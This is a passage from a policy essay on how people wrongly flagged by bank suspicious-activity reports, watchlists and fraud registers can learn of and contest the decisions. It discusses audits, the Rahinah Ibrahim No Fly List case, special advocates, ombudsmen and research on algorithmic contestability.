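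Contact with the bank is a poor measure of how often reports are used, because an officer can read a report in the database without contacting the bank. Authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches of bank reports of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. About 96% of those searches went through agencies that have integrated the data with their own systems. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) notes that FinCEN does not track how agencies use the data they download.

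FinCEN defends the reports mainly with figures from two agencies. The FBI arrested 5,957 people in fiscal year 2025 whom it could tie to bank reports, and secured convictions of 2,795. At the IRS's criminal division, 88.6% of the cases opened that year had at least one report on the main subject, but only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) uses that last percentage to reach its figure of 275. It estimates that the division opened 2,631 investigations in the year, because the IRS had not yet published the real total. Of those, 11.7%, or about 308, began with a bank report of any kind, and 89.3% of that group, or about 275, began with a SAR. Anthony's number is therefore roughly right for SARs and slightly too low for all reports. Even assuming that a report prompted every FBI arrest, he gets a success rate of 0.02%.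 But most of the 28.7 million reports in that calculation are cash reports, which banks file automatically, without accusing anyone.

GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. That figure doesn't cover SARs, though people sometimes compare it with the 4% as if both measured suspicion.

None of these figures is an error rate. Officers may not follow up a report on a real launderer because the sums were too small to pursue, and they may open an inquiry into an honest person who quickly clears it up. It is also unclear what counts as "wrong". The bank that reported Mercer complied with the law, which required only suspicion, and her deposits were suspicious. A system can lawfully report thousands of innocent people, and the damage comes when a bank treats the suspicion as if it were proven and closes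 the account.

The survey's figures on structuring also bear on Mercer. Among banks that recorded their alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned structuring, and the police followed up on 3,545 structuring SARs. If the 18% held across all 19 banks, there were about 2.9 million structuring alerts, or roughly 800 for every police inquiry. The true rate of inquiries could be much higher, because some of the banks may not have recorded inquiries by type.

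### How many accounts banks close

Financial Conduct Authority figures reported by newspapers in July 2023 put account closures in Britain at just over 343,000 in the financial year 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. In February 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that large banks had closed more than 140,000 small business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of those they held. Many of the closed accounts must have belonged to fraudsters, who open accounts to move stolen money. Neither count distinguishes those accounts from the accounts of customers like Mercer.

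The United States has no published total of closures, so researchers rely on complaints. For *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025), the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff searched three years of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They found 8,056 from people who said a bank or payment company had improperly closed an account, and 3,899 from people who could not open one. Just over half of the closure complaints were about four banks: JPMorgan Chase (1,423), Wells Fargo (1,053), Bank of America (988) and Citigroup (742). Hundreds of the complaints mentioned the lack of an explanation.

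A Discover Bank customer deposited a company cheque and moved the money to a savings account elsewhere. An agent told the customer that this could set off fraud detection and that there was no way to appeal.

The staff guessed that closures "could be a problem facing millions of people", since most people with a grievance never write to a federal agency. The complaints give only the customer's side, and the largest banks would get the most complaints even if they were no worse than the others. But the analysis does show that the problem has affected at least thousands of people, many of whom had to wait weeks for their own money.

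Complaints are even less useful for finding out why banks close accounts. Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025) reports that only 35 complaints in the bureau's data blamed political or religious bias, and none offered proof. This is weak evidence that such bias is rare, because a customer whose letter cites the bank's strategy cannot know that an employee disliked her politics. She will instead complain about not being told why.

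A newer wave of closures shows how hard it is to say what would count as a mistake. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, June 2026) reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months, and that experts believed banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. The main documents are an executive order in May, a joint advisory from FinCEN and the bank regulators on 5 June, and a consumer bureau statement on 8 June about lending to immigrants. They are listed in *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the policy. ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) described the Treasury as drawing banks more deeply into the crackdown.

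The order told the Treasury to warn banks about customers who open accounts without proof of legal status, using an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), a tax number for people who cannot get a Social Security number. NCLC's *New Presidential Order on Bank Accounts and ITINs* (2026) explains that the order does not force banks to close anyone's account for having an ITIN. The link between the order and the closures is plausible but unproven, and some closures may have come before the order. If a bank did drop a customer over her tax number, it may have had all its facts right, leaving her nothing to correct. She would need to challenge the policy, which she can't do without knowing it was the reason.

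### Auditing the watchlist

For the terrorist watchlist there are real audits, because the Justice Department's inspector general has access to the files. They are old.

In 2007 the inspector general's staff examined 105 watchlist records that had already passed through the routine quality checks of the Threat Screening Center (then called the Terrorist Screening Center). They found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. They also reviewed the watchlist records involved in travellers' complaints that the Center had finished reviewing since the start of 2005, and reported that 45% were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly on the list. Some of these errors were presumably minor, such as a missing date, and people who complain are more likely than others to have errors in their records.

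A 2009 audit of the FBI's nominations to the terrorist watchlist found that 35% of the identities it had nominated came from cases that no longer had a current terrorism designation. In the closed cases sampled, the FBI had failed to remove the subject from the list in 8% and had been late to do so in 72%. It had also failed to nominate the subjects of 15% of the terrorism investigations sampled. The FBI's errors included leaving people off the list as well as keeping them on it, which gives some support to officials who say they are not simply padding it.

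In 2014 the inspector general re-examined the names that officials had moved up in bulk after the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service, the auditors questioned whether the Center could be sure it had reviewed every altered record and restored it to the right status.

DHS TRIP had received more than 185,000 inquiries by September 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *No Fly List*. If 98% of the people who inquired were not on the watchlist, as is the case now, about 3,700 were. The 98% rate is good evidence that most complaints come from mistaken identity and ordinary airport delays. It is not evidence of whether the government was right about the 3,700, and the government does not routinely publish how many such people it removes from the list.

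### Rahinah Ibrahim's form

The best-documented error on the No Fly List came from a misread form. In November 2004, Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, to a terrorism database. The form listed several other watchlists, with instructions to tick the ones to which she should not be added. Kelley left the No Fly List box blank, thinking this would keep her off the list, which instead added her to it.

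On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. She was to present her research at a Stanford-sponsored conference in Hawaii and then travel on to Malaysia. She was recovering from surgery and using a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then told her that her name was off the No Fly List, and she flew the next day after extra screening. When she tried to return in March, she could not board. The State Department had revoked her student visa at the end of January without telling her.

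She applied for redress and had already sued by the time she received a reply in 2006. The letter said, in substance, that the government had made any necessary corrections to its records, but it did not say whether any had been necessary.

The government fought the case for eight years. It twice persuaded the district court to dismiss all or part of the case, and each time the Ninth Circuit revived claims. It also invoked the state secrets privilege. Kelley learned of his mistake in 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath before the trial. The trial, held that December, was the first about the No Fly List, and the judge closed much of it to the public. Ibrahim testified from abroad because she had no visa. The government conceded that she posed no threat to national security and never had.

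In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* that the government had violated Ibrahim's right to due process. He ordered officials to trace the effects of the wrongly marked form through all their databases, correct them, and tell her that she was no longer on the No Fly List. He compared a wrong entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away", because agencies copy it from one system to another. The ruling did not get her visa back. Her lawyers later asked for more than $3 million in fees for the litigation that uncovered the error.

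Defenders of official review can point out that officials took her off the No Fly List within a day of the airport incident. But nobody found out at the time why she had been on it, and her troubles continued. A judge who read only the sealed file would have seen a completed nomination form with no apparent error. Finding the mistake required questioning the man who filled in the form, and neither DHS TRIP nor the deferential review in Khalid's case provides for that.

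The trial also revealed that in 2009 officials had put Ibrahim back on the wider watchlist under what Alsup called a "secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard". According to the Congressional Research Service, the government claimed that the nature of the exception was a state secret. An auditor who tested every listing against reasonable suspicion might therefore count as errors some listings that officials consider correct.

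One case cannot give a rate. Kelley's mistake was simple, and the form invited it, so other agents may well have made it too.

### A lawsuit over Global Entry

Three people who observed or protested against immigration raids allege that the government revoked their trusted-traveller status in retaliation. They and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued the Department of Homeland Security in San Diego on 24 July 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *Lawsuit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026). The status gives pre-vetted travellers faster screening, and people who lose it can still fly.

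Nicole Cleland, from Minnesota, says she was following a Border Patrol agent by car on 10 January when he addressed her by name and warned her to stop. Three days later she lost her Global Entry membership, which she had held since 2014 and the government had reapproved in 2024, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Woman who lost Global Entry after Border Patrol encounter sues federal government* (2026). A San Diego plaintiff says agents photographed her in a car park and she learned five days later that she had lost her membership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DHS surveilled peaceful protesters and then yanked their Global Entry* (2026).

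Customs and Border Protection, the agency that runs Global Entry, denies revoking anyone's membership over protected speech. It says it can remove members for crimes, for customs or immigration violations, or for an "inability to demonstrate low-risk traveler status". The agency could give that last reason for a revocation with nearly any motive. No court has tested the allegations, and the timing is suggestive at most. The timing would be easier to interpret if the agency published how many members it drops in an ordinary week, and on which ground.

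### Fraud lists and benefit payments

From 2013 until February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a secret register (FSV) of more than 270,000 people it suspected of fraud. They did not know they were on it, so they could not object. Some could not get a payment plan for their debts because they were on the register.

The authority took the register offline after press reports. The Dutch data protection regulator then investigated and fined the authority €3.7 million in April 2022. The regulator found that the authority had no legal basis for the register and that many entries were wrong or out of date. Officials often failed to update an entry when an inquiry found no fraud, so people stayed on the list after the authority had cleared them. American banks lack this kind of feedback, but the tax authority had it in its own files.

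The register mixed proven fraud with tips and hunches, so its size is not a count of false accusations, and it is still unclear how many of the 270,000 listed had done nothing wrong.

Britain's child benefit case of 2025 went wrong in a similar way but came to light much faster. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, matched its records against border data to find parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming. In the autumn it stopped payments to about 23,500 families. The border data often showed a departure but no return. Many people in Northern Ireland, for example, fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so their return never appears in British records. Other parents had booked a flight and not taken it.

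The letters said that, according to government records, the parents had left the country. Anyone who had spent the month at work in Belfast knew at once what was wrong and could prove it with a payslip. Parents complained to journalists and members of Parliament, and within weeks the tax authority had apologised, begun to review the cases and promised to contact people before stopping their money. Disclosure or secrecy did not change how accurate either program was, but the British parents, who were best placed to spot the errors, could see them. The Dutch errors stayed hidden for more than six years.

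### The numbers nobody publishes

Some of the missing figures would take new work, while others are sitting in somebody's files.

| Missing figure | Who has the raw material | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| The share of SARs that concern people who did nothing wrong | Police agencies, in case files and search logs | The Justice Department, which owes the Treasury annual statistics on the use of the reports |
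| How many accounts banks close after a SAR, and how many they later restore | The banks | Bank supervisors; in Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority |
| How many listed travellers reply to the government's summary, and how many of them get off the list | The Threat Screening Center and TSA | The Department of Homeland Security |
| The share of watchlist entries that fail the government's own standard | The Threat Screening Center | The Justice Department's inspector general |
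| How many fraud blocks and benefit stops turn out to be mistaken | Banks and benefits agencies | Their regulators and national auditors |

The figures on SARs are the hardest to obtain. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies largely do not collect data on how the reports affect their cases, so the Justice Department would first have to require them to. Agencies that download the reports must keep access logs under their agreements with FinCEN. Those logs could show how many SARs anyone opens, but not how many were right.

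Figures on account closures are closer to being available. *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (Ni, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors have demanded closure data from banks. The prosecutors are interested in political cases, but the same data would show how many closures followed a SAR. Ombudsmen, who can read a bank's file, also publish outcomes, but only for customers who complained.

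The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog that can read classified files, published a report on the watchlist in January 2025. Within days, President Trump dismissed three of its members, which left it without a quorum. The inspector general could estimate the error rate instead. If auditors drew 105 records at random, as many as they tested in 2007, and found errors in 38% of them, the true rate would very likely be between 29% and 47%. Even that wide range would give the public far more information than it has now, without the government having to reveal any names.

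## Whether someone else can contest on the person's behalf

An audit could show how many watchlist entries are wrong, but it would not take anybody's name off the list. For that, somebody has to argue the individual case, and if the person is not allowed to see the file, it must be somebody who is. There are five such stand-ins: a judge who reads the closed evidence alone, a special advocate, a financial ombudsman, a data protection authority, and an Ombudsperson who reviews one of the United Nations' sanctions lists.

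How well someone can contest a decision on the person's behalf depends mostly on whether they see the whole file, may talk to the person after reading it, and can overturn the decision. It would also help to know how often they overturn decisions, but most don't publish that figure.

### A judge alone with the file

In the simplest arrangement, a judge reviews the government's sealed file with nobody there to represent the person, then upholds or overturns the decision. Khalid's appeal was handled this way. The judge sees only what the government submits and cannot ask the person about a closed allegation without revealing it.

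A new American case shows what a judge can do alone. In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to deport noncitizens on classified evidence, but the government did not use it until July 2026. One of the court's five members, all ordinary federal judges assigned by the Chief Justice, considers the government's application before any public hearing. According to the law professor Steve Vladeck's *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*, Chief Judge Joan Ericksen questioned the government's lawyers on 16 July, the day after the first application arrived. She asked how the actions of the woman they wanted to deport fitted the parts of the terrorism definition they were relying on. Their answers persuaded her that the government "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration".

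A judge can spot a missing step in a legal argument without help, because the judge knows the statute as well as the government's lawyers do. A missing fact is much harder for the judge to spot, as in Khalid's case.

For some people this is the only review. According to Vladeck, the government could use this court to deport someone who never had lawful immigration status without telling them why. Only the judge and the appeals court would know the reasons. Chief Judge Ericksen points out in her published *Message* that at least four life-tenured judges would review a contested case, counting the appeal. That is better than review by an immigration judge who works for the Justice Department. Dawgert (2026), in *How the ATRC Could Be Good for the U.S. Immigration System*, sees the court as potentially more legitimate than ordinary immigration proceedings for similar reasons. But all of the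 judges would read the same one-sided file, so they may all miss the same thing.

Nobody has a good figure for how often judges in this position overturn a decision. The D.C. Circuit upheld the orders against both Busic and Khalid, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### The special advocate

Britain gives the judge somebody to listen to. A closed hearing there runs roughly like this:

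1. The minister's lawyers divide the evidence into an open part and a closed part. They must also include documents that damage their own case.
2. A government law officer appoints the special advocate, who at this stage can meet the person and hear their side.
3. The government gives the advocate the closed material. From then on the advocate may not discuss the case with the person, or with the person's own lawyers, unless the court allows it.
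4. The advocate argues that the government could safely disclose more. Whatever the advocate wins here goes to the person, who can then answer it.
5. In the closed hearing, the advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and attacks the evidence that has stayed secret.
6. The judge decides, and often writes a closed judgment alongside the open one.

The person may still write to the advocate after step 3, through a lawyer, but the advocate may only acknowledge the letter. To ask the person a question, the advocate has to apply to the court, which tells the minister, who may object. The government therefore sees the question before the person does. If the advocate applies to ask whether the person was in Leeds on a certain weekend, the government can tell which part of its case she thinks is weak. If the court allows the question, the person may work out where the secret evidence comes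 from. These risks help explain why advocates seldom ask about anything important.

In 2011, special advocates complained to the government about the contact rule in response to a consultation. They also said that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses, that the government served material late or with passages blacked out, and that the hearings admitted second- and third-hand hearsay. An advocate sees far more of the file than the person does, but may not see all of it.

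Advocates cannot overturn anything themselves; they have to persuade the judge, and there is no published count of how often they do. In one fairly well-known success, which emerged in 2006, a special advocate noticed that the government had made contradictory secret allegations about the same false passport in two men's cases before the Special Immigration Appeals Commission. The advocate happened to be acting in both cases and could see the contradiction without an explanation from either man. If the cases had gone to different advocates, probably nobody would have found out.

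### The advocates who stopped taking cases

The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims, such as those brought by people suing the government over mistreatment abroad. Parliament required a review after five years. The retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley carried it out, and the UK government published his *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* in November 2022, more than four years late. The government's submission to the review was still unpublished when the special advocates replied to it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021).

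Ouseley described some of the problems as urgent. A year later, ministers had still not responded, and Angus McCullough, one of the most experienced special advocates, announced in UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) that he would take no new appointments. He accepted that the system was unfair by design, but Law Gazette quotes him as saying it was "quite another" thing to make that worse by failing to resource the advocates properly. The excluded parties suffered as a result, and might not even know it.

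In April 2024, 25 special advocates, 16 of them King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024).

*The Government response to the independent report* followed within weeks. In it, ministers maintained that closed hearings properly balance open justice with national security, and they accepted some of Ouseley's recommendations and rejected others. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) objected that the government had not committed to a date or concrete steps even for some of the key recommendations it accepted, and said he would not return until it had carried out the recommendations.

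Ouseley proposed that special advocates be able to make private representations to the government's side during settlement talks. Law Gazette reports that the government rejected this as neither necessary nor appropriate. A claimant deciding whether to settle does not know how strong the secret evidence is. Under Ouseley's proposal, a special advocate who did know could at least have told the government's negotiators if their case was weaker than they thought.

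Closed hearings have continued since. The UK government's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) is the latest of the yearly reports that the 2013 Act requires. These reports must include the number of applications, declarations and judgments, but not how often a special advocate changed the result, which would be a much better guide to whether the system works. There is little public sign that ministers have met the advocates' main complaints, and the basic rule that advocates stop talking to the person after reading the file has not changed.

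### Cleared counsel in the Removal Court

The Alien Terrorist Removal Court has a version of the special advocate, but only for lawful permanent residents. The statute provides for a lawyer with a security clearance to read the classified evidence and challenge it before the judge. A lawyer who tells the client what the evidence contains faces at least ten years in prison, whereas British special advocates can apply for permission to speak to the person they represent.

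The first person to need such a lawyer was Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan living in Texas, whom the FBI arrested on 28 July 2026. Beck (2026), who watched her first hearing two days later, reported in *Dispatch* that the judge had to ask the government's lead lawyer three times for the allegations in plain English. He then read out most of an unclassified summary, which alleged that Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to Islamic State, had "supported" a plot by her son and son-in-law to attack Americans on Election Day 2024, and had tried to indoctrinate her children. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty to related charges, but nobody charged her with a crime.

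The summary was better than Khalid's because it named the organisation and the plot. But it was vague about what she had done to support the plot, and her lawyers said they would object to it. Under the statute, the case ends if the judge finds the summary inadequate and the government does not win an appeal, unless the person's presence in the country and the summary itself would both probably cause serious harm.

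One of her two public defenders already had a clearance and the other was waiting for one. The government offered them 177 pages of unclassified material but would not share the classified evidence "absent an order from the Court", according to their motion, which Law & Crime quotes. Ericksen presumed that cleared counsel could see it and said she would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. She asked for written arguments.

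The judge never had to rule on the constitutional challenges. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026), of 17 August, set a hearing on Haji Zada's release for 27 August and deferred the challenges until both sides had briefed them. By the end of the month, Haji Zada had agreed that she was an "alien terrorist" subject to removal, and the government had deported her to Afghanistan, according to The Express Tribune's *Afghan woman deported from US in first use of secretive terrorism court* (2026). Her lawyer, Matthew Farley, said that her consent did not endorse the court, and predicted that a judge would strike the court down once asked.

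The Justice Department called the outcome a win for the rule of law. The public record does not show why she gave up. She may have seen that the government had a strong case, but being in custody and unable to find out how strong the evidence was would also have been a good reason to give up. The case does show that a right to cleared counsel does little until a judge enforces it. For at least the first two weeks, while she was in detention, her lawyers had no access to the evidence they were supposed to challenge.

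### The financial ombudsman

Bank customers have no special advocates. In Britain, they and small businesses can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free once the bank has had eight weeks to deal with it.

The service's guidance for banks, *Bank account closures*, lists what the service normally asks them for: a clear explanation of the closure, evidence to support it, evidence of any legal obligation behind it, the relevant internal policies, staff notes of contact with the customer, and account statements. The list does not include the bank's suspicion report, and an ombudsman can usually do without it, since the question is whether the bank had fair grounds to close the account. According to the guidance, banks also do not have to explain a closure to the customer, which remains true wherever Britain's new duty to explain does not apply.

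The ombudsman therefore learns the reason even when the customer may not. The service's rules let it accept evidence in confidence and give the customer only an edited version, a summary or a description. After reading the bank's file, its staff can still phone the customer, as long as they don't reveal the confidential part. If they find against the bank, they can order it to pay compensation or reopen the account, and the decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. On paper, this is the best of the five arrangements.

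A complaint to the ombudsman may fail even if the bank's suspicion was wrong. The ombudsman asks whether the decision was reasonable, which the guidance also tells banks to consider, and a bank can reasonably suspect an innocent person.

Uphold rates do not show how often this happens. The service upholds roughly a third of the complaints it decides, but that covers everything from car loans to insurance, and its figures for current accounts mix closures with disputes about fees and payments. Even a rate for closures alone would combine complaints upheld because the bank handled the closure badly with those upheld because its suspicion was unfair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 customers complain after a bank closes their accounts on suspicion, and the service upholds 30 of the complaints. In 24 of them the bank gave too little notice or held the money too long, and in six the suspicion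 itself had no fair basis. The published rate would be 30%, but the relevant rate for a wrongly suspected customer would be 6%. A researcher could separate the two groups by reading the ombudsmen's final decisions, which the service publishes, but could not do so for complaints that settle earlier.

Two case notes from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme are consistent with that guess about the mix. In the scheme's *Bank should have given notice and reason for closing account* (2025), a man it calls John learned from a blog post that the bank had closed his company's account. The bank had telephoned without leaving messages and emailed an old address. Its letter promised at least 14 days' notice, but it gave none. It also took 25 business days instead of five to acknowledge his complaint, and offered him $750 for that delay, which the company accepted. The bank's records showed every fault,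 so the investigators did not need John to explain anything. They also did not have to decide whether the bank had been right to drop him.

The other customer, Dave, wanted a better explanation. The bank had told him that it closed his accounts after an anti-money-laundering review, which is more than Joan Mercer was told. In *Bank under no obligation to give reason for closing account* (2026), the scheme notes that the bank's terms did not require it to give a reason, and that Dave withdrew his complaint. The note does not mention any inquiry into whether the review had reached the right answer.

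### When a data protection authority checks the file

European police can refuse to show a person their own file if disclosure would harm an investigation or public security. Under the EU's 2016 directive on police data, the person can then ask the data protection authority to examine the file for them, which is called indirect access. The authority checks whether the police hold the data lawfully, and it can order corrections or deletions. It must at least tell the person that it has carried out all the necessary checks and that the person can go to court.

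The person learns very little from that minimum reply, because it is the same whether the authority found nothing, deleted half the file, or confirmed that the police suspect them of something serious.

The EU's Court of Justice considered such a reply in November 2023, in case C-333/22. In 2016 a man known as BA in the case needed a security certificate to help set up and take down the facilities for a conference in Brussels. The Belgian authorities refused it because their records showed that he had taken part in ten demonstrations since 2007. In 2020 he asked the body that supervises Belgian police data for access to his file. Belgian law allowed only indirect access, and the supervisors replied that they had made the necessary checks. He and a human rights group went to court, where the first court ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

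The Court of Justice held that when the authority closes its check, it makes a decision that binds the person, who must be able to ask a court to review it. The Court upheld the rule that permits a minimum reply, on two conditions. The authority must consider whether it can safely say more. If it gives only the minimum, the national court must be able to examine the authority's reasons and the evidence behind them, using procedures that reconcile secrecy with the person's right to be heard.

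This means a judge now reviews the checker's work. But BA's judge would be in much the same position as Khalid's, reading a file the applicant has not seen. The ruling does not require anybody to tell BA what the police hold, except as far as it is safe to do so.

Indirect access can work well for finding legal faults. A specialist can judge whether the police may keep a record of a lawful demonstration for nine years without talking to BA. But indirect access is a poor way to find factual errors, since the authority has nothing to compare the file with unless it asks him. It also does not change the original decision, so deleting the ten entries would not by itself have given BA his certificate.

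Some countries offer bank customers the same route. In France, a customer who wants to see the data a bank holds for money laundering checks has to go through the national data protection authority. The authority can pass the data on only if the French financial intelligence unit agrees that this would not reveal a report of suspicious activity. Under the police directive, data protection authorities must publish a yearly account of their work but don't have to count the files they corrected, so how often indirect access succeeds is mostly unknown.

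### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and organisations that it links to Islamic State or Al-Qaida. States must freeze their money and refuse them entry. After the European judges first ruled for Yassin Kadi, the Council created an independent Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal.

1. A listed person sends a petition, which costs nothing.
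2. For about four months the Ombudsperson collects information from governments, including the one that proposed the listing.
3. For another two months or so the Ombudsperson talks to the petitioner, often face to face, and puts the allegations to them as far as the governments allow.
4. The Ombudsperson reports to the Council's sanctions committee on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.
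5. If the recommendation is removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes to keep it, or one of them takes the matter to the full Council.

The Ombudsperson cannot make a government hand over intelligence, and so may see less of the secret file than a special advocate. But the contact rule is the reverse of the British one, because the purpose of the third step is for the Ombudsperson to talk to the petitioner after reading the file. Kadi was removed from the UN list through this process in October 2012, nine months before he won *Kadi II*.

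Petitioners to the United Nations Ombudsperson have won most of their cases, but their success rate has fallen. In a 2019 report to the Council, the office counted 74 cases that had gone through the full process, of which petitioners had won 57, or 77%. By its 26th report, in early 2024, the total had reached 100, with 70 petitions granted and 30 denied. Petitioners therefore won 13 of the 26 cases completed between the two reports.

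The 70% success rate does not mean that 70% of the list was wrong, because people choose whether to petition, and those with a good answer are more likely to petition than a commander in hiding. Suppose a list has 300 names, 60 of them mistakes. If 50 of those 60 people petition, along with 20 who belong on the list, and the Ombudsperson decides every case correctly, 71% of petitions succeed though only 20% of the names were wrong. The Ombudsperson also judges whether a person belongs on the list now, so someone who financed Al-Qaida in 1999 and broke with it years ago can win even though the original listing was correct. The fall to 50% might mean that the weakest listings, many of them from the months after September 2001, have already been removed, but 26 cases are too few to be sure.

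The counts show that a reviewer who talks to the person, and whose recommendation normally takes effect, regularly gets names removed. People on most other UN sanctions lists have only a contact office with weaker powers.

### When only the person knows the explanation

The main objection to all these stand-ins is that they cannot supply information missing from a file, although they can dispute what it contains. Lord Justice Sedley's point about ten minutes of well-informed questions assumed that someone had told the questioner the relevant facts.

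| Reviewer | Sees | Can question the person after reading the file | Can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | What the government submits | Only in open court, and not about closed allegations | Yes |
| Special advocate | The closed material the government serves | Only if the court allows it, after the minister has seen the question | No, but can persuade the judge |
| Cleared counsel in the Removal Court | The classified evidence, if the judge enforces the right | No | No, but can persuade the judge |
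| UK financial ombudsman | What the bank supplies on request | Yes, without passing on confidential evidence | Yes |
| Data protection authority | The police or bank file | Yes, though it need not | Only the data, usually |
| UN Ombudsperson | What governments choose to share | Yes | In effect, yes |

Joan Mercer's own objection would decide her case, because the insurance policy that explains her deposits is in none of the bank's records. A judge who read the file would see years of deposits just under $10,000 and find the suspicion reasonable. A special advocate could suggest that shopkeepers sometimes have other motives, but would have no evidence of hers. Even if the advocate had met her beforehand, it would probably not have helped, since she had no reason to mention her insurance. A data protection authority would confirm that the bank had recorded every deposit correctly.

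An ombudsman of the British kind, which Ohio does not have, could call her, ask why she banks twice a week, and hear about the insurance without revealing any report. The ombudsman would still have to decide whether it was unfair of the bank to close the account without asking her that question, but her explanation would then be on file.

Rahinah Ibrahim, by contrast, had no innocent explanation to offer, because she had done nothing that needed one. If the government had told her that an FBI agent had nominated her, she could only have repeated that she was not a terrorist. The agent had misread a form, and a special advocate, or an ombudsman with the power to interview officials, could have found the mistake by questioning him, without speaking to Ibrahim.

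When a bank suspects a customer, the question is usually the purpose of an ordinary transaction, which the customer knows. The Mercer kind of error is therefore probably the more common one at banks, and a reviewer who cannot talk to the customer will rarely catch it. Watchlists produce more of both kinds. Auditors found clerical errors in 2007 without the traveller's help, but a reviewer would need that help to recognise a false tip from an estranged relative.

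Open questions also don't work for every allegation. An ombudsman can ask Mercer about her deposits because she already knows she makes them. But if the allegation itself would reveal who the informant is, nobody can ask the person about it, so a stand-in gains no advantage from being free to talk to them.

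## Whether errors can be corrected without giving reasons

An ombudsman could clear Joan Mercer with one phone call, but most people whom a system wrongly flags never get such a call, and some allegations are so sensitive that nobody may ask the person about them. Banks and agencies might still be able to find and undo mistakes without telling anyone their reasons, depending on what evidence would show that a decision is wrong and who has it.

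### What it takes to overturn a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get an unwelcome decision changed. Recourse accepts the decision as correct and tells the person what to do differently, such as paying off a debt before applying for the loan again. Contestability starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong and looks for evidence that would overturn it. Recourse for Mercer would mean depositing $17,000 once a week and letting the bank file its routine cash report, but her insurer won't cover that much cash in the safe, so she needs to contest the decision.

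Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of customers whose deposits look exactly like Mercer's really are evading the reporting rule, and that the bank acts whenever the probability is above 20%. The bank is wrong about Mercer, who is innocent, yet it has done what its evidence and its own threshold call for. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively incorrect if it does not match the truth, and epistemically incorrect if it departs from what the available facts warrant. Let $x$ be the facts the bank uses about a person, $p(x)$ the true probability that someone with those facts is guilty, and $\tau$ the threshold. The facts warrant action if

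$$p(x) > \tau$$

The bank does not know $p$, so it relies on a model's estimate. A decision can go wrong because that estimate is inaccurate, because the bank's record of $x$ contains mistakes, or because $x$ leaves out something important.

Many researchers have hoped that tools for explaining a model's output would expose such errors. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, finds a small change that would have altered the result. It might show, for example, that a model flags deposits of $8,500 but not of $8,600. If customers that similar deserve the same treatment, the model must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be failing to flag the customer with $8,600. Another tool, LIME, approximates the model around one person with a simple formula that shows whether each factor raises or lowers the result. If it showed that a long history with the bank made a customer look more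 suspicious, the model's estimate would probably be wrong for that customer or a similar one. But the estimate might be 85% when it should be 80%, a difference too small to change any decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case, even if the person's intuition about how the model should behave is right. Most models err somewhere, so this is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision. An explanation can still lead someone to better evidence. It could lead the credit applicant whose file had the wrong number of years at her address to find the correct record, and that record would be the reason to overturn the refusal.

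### Models that disagree, wrong data and overlooked facts

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should make a decision-maker reverse a decision by its own standards.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Other choices would have produced models that are about as accurate overall but disagree about some individuals. Suppose a bank trains 20 such models and 14 of them flag a customer. Six models are wrong if the facts warrant a flag, and 14 are wrong if they don't, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this customer. This estimate depends on the customer's data being accurate and the bank having no good reason to prefer the model it uses.

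A record may be false, and correcting it may reverse the result. The paper recommends letting people see their data and try a limited number of other inputs on the model. With a fraud filter, this would help criminals, who could keep trying amounts until one passed.

Evidence that was not among the model's inputs may change the answer. The paper's example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The paper also proves that, for ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

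Secrecy affects the three differently.

| Evidence | Can the person use it without the reason? | Can a reviewer use it alone? | Mercer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
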